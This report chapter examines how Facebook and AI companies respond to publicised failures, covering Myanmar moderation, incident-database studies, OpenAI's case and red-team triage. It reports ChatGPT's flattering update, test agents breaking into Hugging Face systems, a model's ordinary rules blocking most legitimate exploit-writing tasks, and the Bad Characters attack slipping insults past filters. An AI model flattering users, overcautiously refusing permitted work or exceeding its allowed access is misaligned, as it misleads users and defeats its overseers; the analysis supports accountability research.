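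In *Platform Governance as Reflexive Coordination*, Katzenbach and Gollatz (2017) think that shocks are only the visible part of a much longer negotiation. They compared 31 of Facebook's policy documents from 2005 to 2016 with news coverage. Coverage of hate speech rose sharply in late 2015, when large numbers of refugees were arriving in Europe and German politicians wanted Facebook to do more. Facebook did not change its published hate-speech policy, but it changed its internal guidelines to give migrants some protection. A count of published changes, like the one Marchal and colleagues used, would miss this response.

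How platforms respond to a shock also depends on who is upset by it. In 2017, Procter & Gamble and other large companies stopped advertising on social media after finding their adverts beside violent or distasteful material, particularly on YouTube. The same year, US senators questioned the platforms about Russian disinformation. Hill (2019), in *Empire and the megamachine*, argues that the platforms dealt with the advertisers' concerns more quickly. Advertisers provided more than 85% of the companies' earnings. The changes made for advertisers also caused trouble for people trying to earn money from educational and LGBTQ videos.

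Companies sometimes act only after repeated shocks. *'Definitely not in the business of wanting to be associated'* (Hill, 2023) examines 8chan, an anonymous forum where a gunman posted a manifesto before a mass shooting in August 2019. The companies that provided 8chan's hosting and security dropped it as a client only after this incident, the third of its kind that year.

### Breastfeeding and the war photograph

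Facebook's ban on nudity led to one of the longest disputes over its rules. In 2007, families began to notice that Facebook was deleting photographs of breastfeeding. *Custodians of the Internet* (Gillespie, 2018) describes the campaign that followed. By December 2008, more than 80,000 people had joined a protest group on Facebook, and two dozen women held a "nurse-in" outside its headquarters. In 2009, the company said that it allowed most breastfeeding photographs but not a fully exposed breast. It said it was reviewing thousands of complaints a day and preferred a simple rule to deciding which nudity was obscene.

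The protests grew again in 2012, with nurse-ins at Facebook's headquarters and in 13 other cities. Facebook took at least six years to add an explicit exception for women "actively engaged in breastfeeding", which Katzenbach and Gollatz date to 2013 and Gillespie dates to about May 2014.

Many of the leading campaigners were experienced activists, and several worked in health or education. They knew how to interest reporters and could use Facebook to find other women whose photographs had disappeared. People with the same complaint but less experience or time might not have kept the dispute going as long.

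Even then, some removals continued. Gillespie thinks this was most likely because hundreds of reviewers could not immediately apply a new exception consistently. Some campaigners thought Facebook had changed the emphasis of its policy but not the substance. The date of a rule change therefore may not show when, or whether, the harm stopped.

Facebook reversed itself much faster over a Vietnam War photograph. In September 2016 the Norwegian journalist Tom Egeland posted *The Terror of War*, a 1972 picture of children fleeing a napalm attack, one of them naked. Facebook deleted the post and suspended Egeland. It then deleted the picture from the page of *Aftenposten*, a national newspaper, whose editor responded with a front-page letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. When Norway's prime minister posted the picture, Facebook removed that too. After just over a week and heavy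 coverage worldwide, Facebook restored the picture. The company later said that it would allow more newsworthy material even if it broke the rules.

Reuters reported that trainers had already used this photograph to teach Facebook's moderators what to delete. The press coverage made Facebook reconsider a deliberate decision.

The two disputes aren't equivalent, because restoring a famous photograph is easier than writing an exception that reviewers can apply to millions of ordinary ones, and by 2016 Facebook had faced years of criticism. But the people complaining in 2016 included a newspaper editor and a prime minister, who could get worldwide attention within days. The difference in speed is at least consistent with the idea that access to the press matters.

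### The warnings from Myanmar

In Myanmar, Facebook removed too little, with far worse consequences than the removals people objected to in those disputes. David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who worked there, told PBS that hate speech was already a problem around 2012, when the country had only a few hundred thousand Facebook users. Much of it targeted Muslims, including the Rohingya, a minority in the west of the country.

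Local groups started trying to warn Facebook that year. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford University, raised the problem with a senior executive at the company's headquarters. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Madden said the company wasn't very interested because it saw Myanmar as a "tremendous market opportunity". In March 2015 Matt Schissler gave a presentation at the headquarters on how hate speech was leading to killings. At lunch, an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide, and he said it was a real possibility. Madden gave a similar warning in a talk there in May.

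Facebook did promise to translate its community standards into Burmese, and it published them 14 months later, in September 2015. But it could be very slow to handle individual reports. Activists once complained for six weeks before an employee explained that Facebook had rejected a report because the user had flagged a photograph but not the comment above it. Meanwhile, the number of users grew from 1.2 million in 2014 to 15 million in 2017.

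In 2017 Myanmar's military attacked the Rohingya. Outside investigators put the death toll at at least 6,700, according to Devex's *As hate speech spread in Myanmar*, and close to a million people fled. International investigators later concluded that coordinated online hate campaigns had helped create hostility towards the Rohingya before and during the attacks. Facebook acknowledged it had not done enough. A Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), reported that the company had ignored repeated warnings going back to 2013.

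The people who gave these warnings knew the country, had evidence and spoke to Facebook employees in person. Facebook was therefore slow to act even though it had heard from people who could recognise the harm. It is harder to say why it finally acted. Reporters had begun paying attention to hate speech in Myanmar by 2013, so some coverage was evidently not enough. By 2018 the coverage had increased greatly, but so had the death toll and the pressure from investigators and governments. Because the army did the killing, nobody can know how many lives Facebook would have saved by acting earlier.

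### How Facebook divided its effort

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave US authorities thousands of pages of the company's internal documents, which news organisations then obtained. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, Facebook had sorted the world's countries into tiers at the end of 2019 to decide how much protection to give their elections. The US, India and Brazil were in the top tier and got "war rooms" that monitored the platform continuously. The next tier had five countries and the one after that had 22. In all other countries, Facebook would act on election material only if moderators escalated it to specialist staff.

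The gaps were especially serious in countries that Facebook itself rated at the highest risk. In 2020 it had no classifiers for misinformation in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia. Ethiopia, which was in a civil war by the time the documents came out, also had no classifier for hate speech. Even in India, a top-tier country, one study of anti-Muslim groups found that Facebook missed much of their material because it had no classifiers for Hindi or Bengali.

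Users could also have trouble reporting what the software missed. In January 2021, Facebook had translated only a few of the categories for reporting hate speech into Pashto, one of Afghanistan's main languages, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*.

Facebook's work against misinformation seems to have been concentrated in the US. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a 2020 summary in which 16% of that work went to the rest of the world. National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) cites a similar figure from *The Atlantic*, that 13% of the staff hours spent on misinformation went to places outside the US, where about 90% of users lived. By the second figure, Facebook spent roughly 60 times as many hours per user in the US as elsewhere. The US held a presidential election in 2020, which probably made the difference larger than usual.

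Facebook had a reasonable defence for setting priorities. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that it ranked problems by their scale and severity and by whether it could design an effective remedy, as UN guidance recommends. It had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages. The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’* reports that Facebook said it had spent $13 billion on safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it. Staff estimated that building hate-speech classifiers for a newly prioritised country typically took a year, so Facebook could not have covered every language at once.

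The documents do not show that Facebook neglected these countries because newspapers gave them little coverage. Advertising revenue, US politics and a shortage of trained speakers could also explain the neglect. Marchal and colleagues studied only US and UK outlets, but suggest that companies may be less inclined to respond to bad press in their "secondary markets". Testing this would require comparing local press coverage with enforcement in each country.

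### Myanmar in 2026

A recent test suggests that attention doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. For Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), researchers found 232 Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that they judged serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The researchers waited a month before reporting any posts, and 132 disappeared in that time. They then reported the other 100 through ordinary user accounts. Facebook removed three, then 13 more on appeal, leaving 84 posts, or 36% of the original sample, online.

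The sample doesn't represent all hate speech in Myanmar, because it leaves out the most dangerous posts, which the researchers reported immediately. Users may also have deleted some of the 132 posts themselves. The removals still suggest that Facebook's systems now catch much of this material, but reporting the posts they miss seems to achieve very little.

Facebook also rejected many of the reports after exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that the system may have closed some of them automatically at a deadline, but could not confirm this. Facebook had already said in an internal note from May 2019, described by Platformer, that it would automatically close some reports without resolving them if few people had seen the post or the problem wasn't severe.

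Facebook's global policy had changed again by then. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company, now called Meta, would aim for fewer mistaken removals and focus its automated systems on illegal and severe violations. Facebook removed 12.2 million pieces of hateful content worldwide in the second half of 2024 and 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Some of that drop may reflect fewer mistaken removals, as Meta intended. Meta doesn't publish figures by country, so the size of the policy's effect on Myanmar is unknown. But a decision made in the US can evidently weaken a safeguard that people elsewhere spent years asking for.

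### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like the platforms, many of the largest AI companies are American, serve users around the world, and have reason to follow the English-language press. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of widespread complaints, which looks much like a response to a public shock. AI companies also need people who can recognise harm in each language. They may need fewer such people than Facebook did, because some of a language model's safety training can carry over from one language to another. But this transfer is unreliable, as the Khmer example from Singapore's challenge suggests.

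The comparison between social media platforms and AI companies has limits. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* cautions that the largest US platforms aren't a reliable guide even to other social media. An AI company that depends on subscriptions and business customers can't lose 85% of its revenue to an advertising boycott, though a few large customers might have similar influence. Klonick explains that US law gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post. AI companies would find it harder to use this defence because their own products write the answers.

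The biggest difference is in what a company has to change. Facebook could add a sentence to its nudity rules and then tell its reviewers to apply it. An AI company can also rewrite its published policy in a day, but the model may behave as before until engineers retrain it or add a filter. The company can also change the model without changing the policy. Facebook's enforcement sometimes diverged from its rules, but the gap between policy and model behavior is wider at AI companies, so repeating the study by Marchal and colleagues with their policies would show little about which harms they had fixed.

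Harms are also harder to see in private conversations than in public posts. A post can reach thousands of people, any of whom can report it, and outside groups can collect posts and check later whether they are still there. Often only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person may not realise it is harmful. Ananny and Gillespie found that users of personalised platforms can't tell how widespread a problem is, and this difficulty is therefore greater with chatbots.

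But researchers can test a chatbot more directly than they can test Facebook. The team in Myanmar had to wait for other people to post hate speech to see how Facebook would respond. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times before and after a company announces a fix, and can repeat the test in Burmese.

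## What AI companies changed after public failures

After an AI system fails publicly, the company responsible is much more likely to issue a statement than to announce a fix. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents submitted to the AIAAIC Repository before December 2024. They defined ten kinds of response and used GPT-4 Turbo to look for each in the incident summaries and linked news articles.

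| Reported response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
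| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

AI companies made statements about 489 of the incidents but changed a system's design after only 109. The statements included apologies and promises, but also attempts to blame others. When Tesla was sued over a crash involving its automated driving system, for example, it released the car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault.

Xiao and colleagues also grouped the responses by purpose: acknowledging the harm (54% of incidents), establishing responsibility (47%), providing some remedy (15%) and making some reform (28%). The reform figure seems to include cases where companies only deleted the offending content. Without those cases, there would be at most 238 incidents (22%) that led to design changes, withdrawals or new policies.

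Three of the ten responses count as patches: removals, design changes and withdrawals. Between 121 and 280 incidents (11% to 26%) led to at least one of them, depending on how often they occurred together. The true share could be higher because companies don't announce every change. The counts also contain errors, since GPT-4 Turbo, which recorded the responses, agreed with human coders on 87% of those they checked. Errors matter most for the rarest responses. If the model wrongly recorded a withdrawal in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 47 recorded withdrawals would be false.

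A larger study gives a similar range. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used 9,705 entries from the three main incident databases and found no reported response in 2,803 (29%). Among the entries with a response, between 19.5% and 25.2%, depending on the database, mentioned a restriction on the system or its use. That is roughly 14% to 18% of all entries.

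These figures probably miss many later fixes, because each entry is represented by a single article, usually the first one linked to it, which may have been published before the company changed anything. The researchers also didn't check whether companies had made the changes they announced, or whether those changes worked. The share of entries without a response ranged from 5% in the AIID to 35% in the OECD's monitor, so it clearly depends on how each database collects its entries.

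Richards and colleagues found that the AIID's editors had tagged responses for only 48 of 962 incidents. In the few official statements, companies said they would improve but not how. The researchers saw tentative signs that organisations get a more substantial response than individual users. They write that Microsoft responded with only a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organisation. This comparison is weak, because Xiao and colleagues record that Microsoft also shut Tay down permanently, which was a bigger change for users than an investigation.

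All these studies start with failures that were already public, so they can show how often a reported change followed, but not whether the companies would have made fewer changes without the publicity.

### Why organisations abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, 16 of them outside the US. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly by choice. They usually gave no reason, but the order of events can give some evidence of cause.

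Companies tended to answer complaints faster when they drew public attention. Some people noticed that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked less well for users with darker skin, and posted about it on Twitter. Zoom didn't respond until one of the posts went viral. It then invited the post's author to a call. He left the call believing that the company was serious about fixing the problem, but the public didn't learn what it had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that complaints handled privately, as this one was, were less likely to be resolved or to lead to the system's removal.

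Press coverage seems to have mattered in Oregon. The state's human services department had spent four years piloting an algorithm that predicted child maltreatment, and two weeks after an Associated Press story, it decided to stop. US Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department immediately after the story to ask about racial bias, so the story may have influenced the department partly through him.

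Lawsuits took much longer. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut many disabled people's home care hours, and the state abandoned it three years later, after a court ruled against it. In a similar case in Idaho, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent about 2,000 hours and paid experts more than $40,000. But the settlement restored the original care budgets, whereas most organisations that abandoned an algorithm left its past decisions in place. Oregon, for example, did not reopen the child welfare investigations it had closed.

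A regulator can act faster than a court. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately and to report its measures within 20 days. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring. The cause of these changes is clearer than in most cases because they followed a specific order.

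Johnson and colleagues chose campaigns with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline, which favours campaigns that attracted attention. Many of the systems were also easy to replace. A state agency can go back to having people assess benefit claims, but a company whose main product is a chatbot has much stronger reasons to repair it than abandon it.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI mentioned sycophancy in a footnote to its GPT-4 system card. Two years later, the way it trained its April 2025 update made the problem worse.

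OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answers more likely and others less likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

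The usual checks before release didn't reveal the model's sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. The model did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new model before it is released. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. They felt that something was off, but users had rated the model well, and OpenAI trusted the ratings. It later described this as "the wrong call". A more diverse team might not have helped here, because the existing testers had raised a concern and OpenAI gave it too little weight.

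OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become overly obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a deeplearning.ai news article. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. That may be why OpenAI changed the prompt before restoring the previous version.

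OpenAI also announced longer-term changes. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to delay a release, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions. It planned to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback.

Users' reactions very probably caused the rollback, since OpenAI says it was monitoring their feedback that weekend. It is harder to say whether public complaints mattered more than private feedback. OpenAI also had an unusually easy remedy, because it could return to a version it had been running the week before.

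Users contributed to both the failure and its discovery. They had rated flattering individual answers highly, but many of them disliked the flattery once they saw it throughout the product. A company that relies on ratings to find harms could therefore miss those that users enjoy at first.

### Self-harm and emotional dependence

OpenAI says it found before GPT-4's release that people who deliberately probed an early version could get advice on self-harm or encouragement to do it. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and built tests to measure how often it gave self-harm advice. Publicity about GPT-4 can't have prompted this work, because the public hadn't seen the model yet.

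The tests used prompts written to draw out forbidden content, so they were better suited to detecting failures when a user asks for a method of self-harm than when one gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot. Users and families made several of the less obvious failures public.

One public failure involved Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. Shortly after the charity dismissed its helpline staff, an Instagram user described harmful advice Tessa had given her. Johnson and colleagues report that the charity's vice-president of communications accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it when other users were outraged. The charity later abandoned the chatbot. The retraction is fairly good evidence that public pressure changed how the charity treated the complaint, because the user's account alone hadn't persuaded it.

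In another case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, for negligence. Her teenage son had died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to one of the chatbots. Popchanovska and colleagues record that after the lawsuit, the company announced several hires, including more safety engineers and new heads of content policy and of trust and safety. The new staff may make the product safer, but hiring them is not itself a patch.

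OpenAI's changes are harder to connect to a single event. In May 2025 it said its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-launch checks. It also said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and promised to make such use a bigger part of its safety work. Later that year, the parents of a teenager sued the company.

After criticism of how ChatGPT treated users in distress, OpenAI changed the chatbot's answers to questions about personal challenges and added reminders to take breaks, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. A reminder may interrupt a long session, but it doesn't change the model's responses if the user continues.

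By September 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Sixteen months earlier, it had said it lacked tests for emotional reliance. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but so may the growing number of people who used ChatGPT for personal advice and the embarrassment over the flattering update. OpenAI had promised the work before the parents sued. The order of events doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

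### Sexual images of real people

Some makers of image generators have checked for themselves whether their software could produce fake nudes, as OpenAI did before it released DALL-E 2. But OpenAI's stronger defences covered only DALL-E 2, so anyone who wanted a fake nude of a classmate could try other software.

In Almendralejo, a town in Spain, someone used an AI app to alter photographs of young girls so that they appeared naked. Students at the high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly shared similar images in the summer of 2023, and the school learned of them that October. None of the victims were famous, but both cases led to investigations. The Westfield school promised to teach students about the misuse of AI, and British newspapers began to cover the story after the local council acknowledged it.

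The AIID names no developer for the software in either case, so there was no obvious company to pressure. This is common with deepfakes. Cases with no known developer or user made up 9% of the incidents Richards and colleagues studied, but 29% of those with tagged responses. The responses came from parents, police and lawmakers, who were reacting to the harm and couldn't repair the software.

Xiao and colleagues describe how the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools, leading to a public outcry and a government investigation of Telegram's role. South Korea then banned the possession and viewing of sexually exploitative deepfakes, and Taiwan made it a crime to create and distribute deepfakes. Such laws may deter people from using deepfake software, but the software can still produce the images.

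A company is more likely to make changes when it wants to protect its reputation and reporters can name its product. Synthesia makes AI videos of realistic people speaking. After someone used its service to defame a person, it let only verified business customers create some content and banned topics such as politics and race. But a company that sells an app specifically to undress people in photographs has no reason to regard the images as a failure.

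These cases don't show that famous victims get fixes sooner. When advertisers used a fake version of the actor Tom Hanks, he drew attention to the legal question of who owns a person's face and voice. But the victims in the Westfield case weren't famous, and the AIID's editors tagged 21 responses to it, more than for almost any other incident. The parents' campaign and the press coverage probably explain much of the response, and many other unknown victims have neither.

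### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of OpenAI's security tools had already raised an alert about the agents' suspicious activity on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

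The main attack began on July 8, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11–13. Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in on July 16, according to a blog post by Dubach. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19. The next day it connected the activity with Hugging Face and began containing it, and it told the public on July 21.

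OpenAI later admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Its staff had therefore seen the problem before outsiders did, much as its testers had with the flattering update, and in both cases the company considered the warning and went ahead.

OpenAI announced larger changes on August 18, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said it had paused AI training for two weeks. It had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely, and now expanded the monitoring and set it up to report possible problems automatically. It was also paying more attention to the agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions. It was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding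 it for its results.

Publicity probably had little influence on OpenAI's first steps, because OpenAI took them before disclosing its own role. Hugging Face's announcement four days earlier may have helped OpenAI make the connection, but OpenAI says it had found suspicious activity on its own systems. The August changes came after a month of public scrutiny, during which OpenAI brought in outside organisations to review the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

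*OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI also linked the new safeguards to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That evidence would have given OpenAI good reason to improve its monitoring even if the break-in had never become public.

The publicity seems to have affected other companies. ITPro reports that the incident prompted Anthropic and Meta to admit that their own AI systems had gone rogue. Without the first disclosure, those failures might have stayed private for longer.

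### Two flaws in how computers read text

The best comparison of a widely publicised flaw with a less publicised one comes from the University of Cambridge. Researchers found two closely related problems with Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number. Some Unicode characters are invisible, some look identical to others, and some change the order of text on the screen, so a person and a computer can read the same text differently.

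The researchers first used this against language systems, in an attack called Bad Characters. For example, someone could put an invisible character in the middle of an insult. People would see the insult as usual, but a hate speech filter would receive a different sequence of characters and might let it through. The attack also worked on translation software.

The researchers told the companies whose systems they had broken about the attacks and suggested defences. Boucher (2024) writes in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that almost nothing had changed more than two years later. The exception was Google Translate, which resisted invisible and lookalike characters but not the characters that reorder text. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* likewise records that most of the model providers made no fix at the time.

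The researchers then found that similar tricks worked on computer programs. In this attack, called Trojan Source, a programmer reviewing code sees one set of instructions while the computer carries out another. This time they warned many of the affected organisations in advance and agreed to publish 99 days after the disclosure process began. They published the attack on November 1, 2021, with a website that received more than 42,000 views in two days. Security blogs and technology news sites covered it widely.

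Three code-hosting services, including GitHub, and four code editors added defences against the attack. The makers of the Rust programming language published a fix at the same time as the researchers published the attack. Most of these fixes covered only some versions of the attack, but the makers of language systems had done much less.

Boucher notes that the press gave Trojan Source much more coverage than Bad Characters, but doesn't think this was the only reason for the difference in response. People who build programming tools expect to release security fixes quickly, while machine-learning teams don't have the same habit. Security and machine-learning staff can each expect the other to deal with a flaw that involves both. Retraining a large model also takes time and money, but this explains only part of the delay, because one defence the researchers proposed was to clean up the text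 before it reached the model, which requires no retraining.

The researchers also handled the two flaws differently. For Bad Characters, they only wrote to contacts at the companies, because they didn't expect bug bounties to accept flaws in machine learning. For Trojan Source, they used bounties and official reporting channels, and obtained two of the standard reference numbers security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Boucher noticed that companies paid more attention once the messages included these numbers. The publication date also gave the companies a deadline. *Talking Trojan (2022)*, a study of the disclosure, calls it a natural experiment for comparing how organisations respond. The differences in handling make it a much less clean experiment on the effect of the press.

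Publicity almost certainly caused one fix. The makers of Julia, a programming language for scientific work, weren't warned in advance. They blocked the attack after the researchers published it, so they probably learned of it from the publication or from someone who had read it. Publicity wasn't always enough, though. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" because it thought code review tools should deal with the problem.

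### How long the changes took

The table shows how long each change took, counted from the earliest known warning and from the first public complaint or report ("publicity"). For emotional reliance, the change is the addition of launch tests, and the earliest known warning is OpenAI's statement in May 2025 that it lacked them.

| Failure | Earliest warning to first change | Publicity to first change | Did publicity cause it? |
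|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by ChatGPT | About 25 months | About 3 days | Users' feedback very probably did, but not necessarily their public posts |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 16 months at most | Unclear | Possibly, along with growing use for personal advice |
| Fake nudes in Westfield | No known change to the software | No known change to the software | Not applicable |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 23 days | 4 days | Probably not the first steps; possibly the later ones |
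| Bad Characters | Over 2 years without a fix at most companies | Over 2 years without a fix at most companies | Not applicable |
| Trojan Source | About 99 days for many products | Same day for many products | Yes for Julia; for others, the deadline probably mattered |
| Oregon's child welfare algorithm | Unclear | 2 weeks | Probably, along with a senator's questions |

The longest delay for a failure that OpenAI fixed depends on what counts as a warning. OpenAI could not have learned from the 2023 footnote on sycophancy that a particular update would flatter people two years later. The delay was much shorter if the warning was the testers' unease before the launch. For the break-in, the June 27 alert concerned the same agents, so the 23 days better reflect how long OpenAI took to act on what it knew.

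The short times between publicity and change are even easier to misread. These cases are known because people complained, sued or published a report, and most are well documented because something changed afterwards. The table omits flaws that companies fixed quietly after an employee noticed them, and including enough of those would make publicity look less necessary. It also omits flaws that companies ignored until the users who reported them gave up, enough of which would make publicity look more necessary.

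As with the platforms' rule changes, a serious failure can cause both the publicity and the fix. OpenAI would have had to contain agents that were breaking into other companies' systems even if no one had written about them. Publicity is a more convincing explanation when an organization had known about the problem for some time and changed its mind only after others heard of it, as the eating disorders charity did with the complaint about Tessa. Even then, the charity may have learned more about the chatbot's behavior from other users who came forward.

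## How a reported failure becomes a fix and then a test

When a company receives a report of a possible failure, it has to decide whether it is one, who should deal with it, and how. OpenAI's red teamers usually record each finding in a set format. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements: the prompt and the answer, a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

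### Triage at OpenAI

Staff first check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If a tester has got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, a policy plainly covers this, so staff only have to judge whether the answer breaks it. That may depend on how much detail the model gave.

Suppose the finding is a picture of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, like the one students in Ghana objected to. Probably no policy mentions fishing taboos, so staff would first have to debate whether one should, and it would be less work to do nothing.

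Some unusual findings are easy to sort because the product's intended behavior is clear. GPT-4o was supposed to use only preset voices, so when it imitated a user's voice, OpenAI could treat any departure from those voices as a fault without deciding whether each one was harmful.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and OpenAI may disagree about what is acceptable. They also expect the format for recording findings to change as conversations with models become longer and more complex. OpenAI doesn't publish how many findings it drops at each step, so outsiders can't tell whether it drops findings about unfamiliar harms more often.

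### Who can get a finding acted on

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) argue in *Organization Matters* that the main obstacle is often inside the organisation. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, two to refine their questions and 15 for the formal study. The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience.

Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A finding that requires a redesign this late can delay the launch, so managers have a reason not to want it. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defending blue team win.

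Another participant belonged to an outside team that tested weather prediction software. The team got the system to produce fabricated disaster reports, which managers at first thought might be useful for social media promotion. When the team also found that it could pause the system's sensors, the managers became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the weakness because it lay in the system's basic design.

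The red teams also tended to have less influence than the people whose work they criticised. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Some organisations avoided arguments about harm by working from a list. One participant tested a government chatbot against four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. Triage is then almost automatic, because it only depends on whether the chatbot produces a listed term. But a harmful answer that contains none of the terms doesn't count as a finding. An engineer at an online shopping company said openly that it did the minimum and would "aim to be the second least" compliant company in AI safety.

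These accounts come from a few people, several of them university researchers, and their managers might have described the same events differently. The study doesn't show how common such pressure is in China, let alone at OpenAI or Google. But it suggests that hiring a better red team will achieve little if the testers can't delay a release. OpenAI launched the flattering ChatGPT update despite its testers' unease, which supports this.

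### Comparing the kinds of fix

Once staff accept a finding, they can choose among several fixes. The speeds in the table are rough because companies have published dates for only a few cases.

| Fix | Usual speed | What it covers | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours to days | Messages that resemble known examples | Blocks some harmless messages |
| Changed instruction | Hours | Every conversation that uses the instruction | Can change answers on other subjects |
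| Refusal training | Days to months | Requests that the model treats as similar | Makes the model refuse some harmless requests |
| Rollback | About a day | Everything that the update changed | Loses the update's improvements |
| Usage limit | Hours to days | Chosen users, or use above a set amount | Restricts people who meant no harm |
| Feature removal | Hours to days | Every use of the feature | Nobody can use the feature |

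A rollback can fix a failure only if an earlier version behaved well, and no company has an old language model that is immune to prompt injection.

Usage limits are useful when the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to follow stricter rules on hacking for accounts it considers risky. It also loosened the rules for some security organisations through its Daybreak Blue programme. In one set of tests, the model had to write a working demonstration of a software flaw. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the ordinary rules and 92% under the programme's rules. The ordinary safeguards therefore block almost all of this work, including legitimate work, and at launch only a limited set of organisations could get an exemption.

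A company can also use a quick fix to gain time for a better one, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions before the rollback. But if the quick fix reduces complaints, the company may never make the better one.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app, which could recognise and label what was in a picture, in May 2015. Within months Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, found that the app was labelling photographs of him and a friend as "gorillas". He posted about it on Twitter and asked what sort of pictures Google had used to train the app. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google then removed the label.

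Removing the "gorilla" label quickly stopped the insult, because the app could no longer apply that label to anyone. But the change did not help the software tell faces apart.

Eight years later the label was still missing. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) attributes this to a continuing fear of repeating the mistake, despite big advances in image recognition. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 587* reports that, in tests, Google's and Apple's apps didn't label primates at all, Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals, and Amazon's app used labels that were too broad.

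The 2015 scandal concerned Google's app, but the database suggests that Apple may have left out primates for fear of a similar scandal. If so, a single incident changed a competitor's product as well as Google's. Neither change required the software to get better at recognising Black people.

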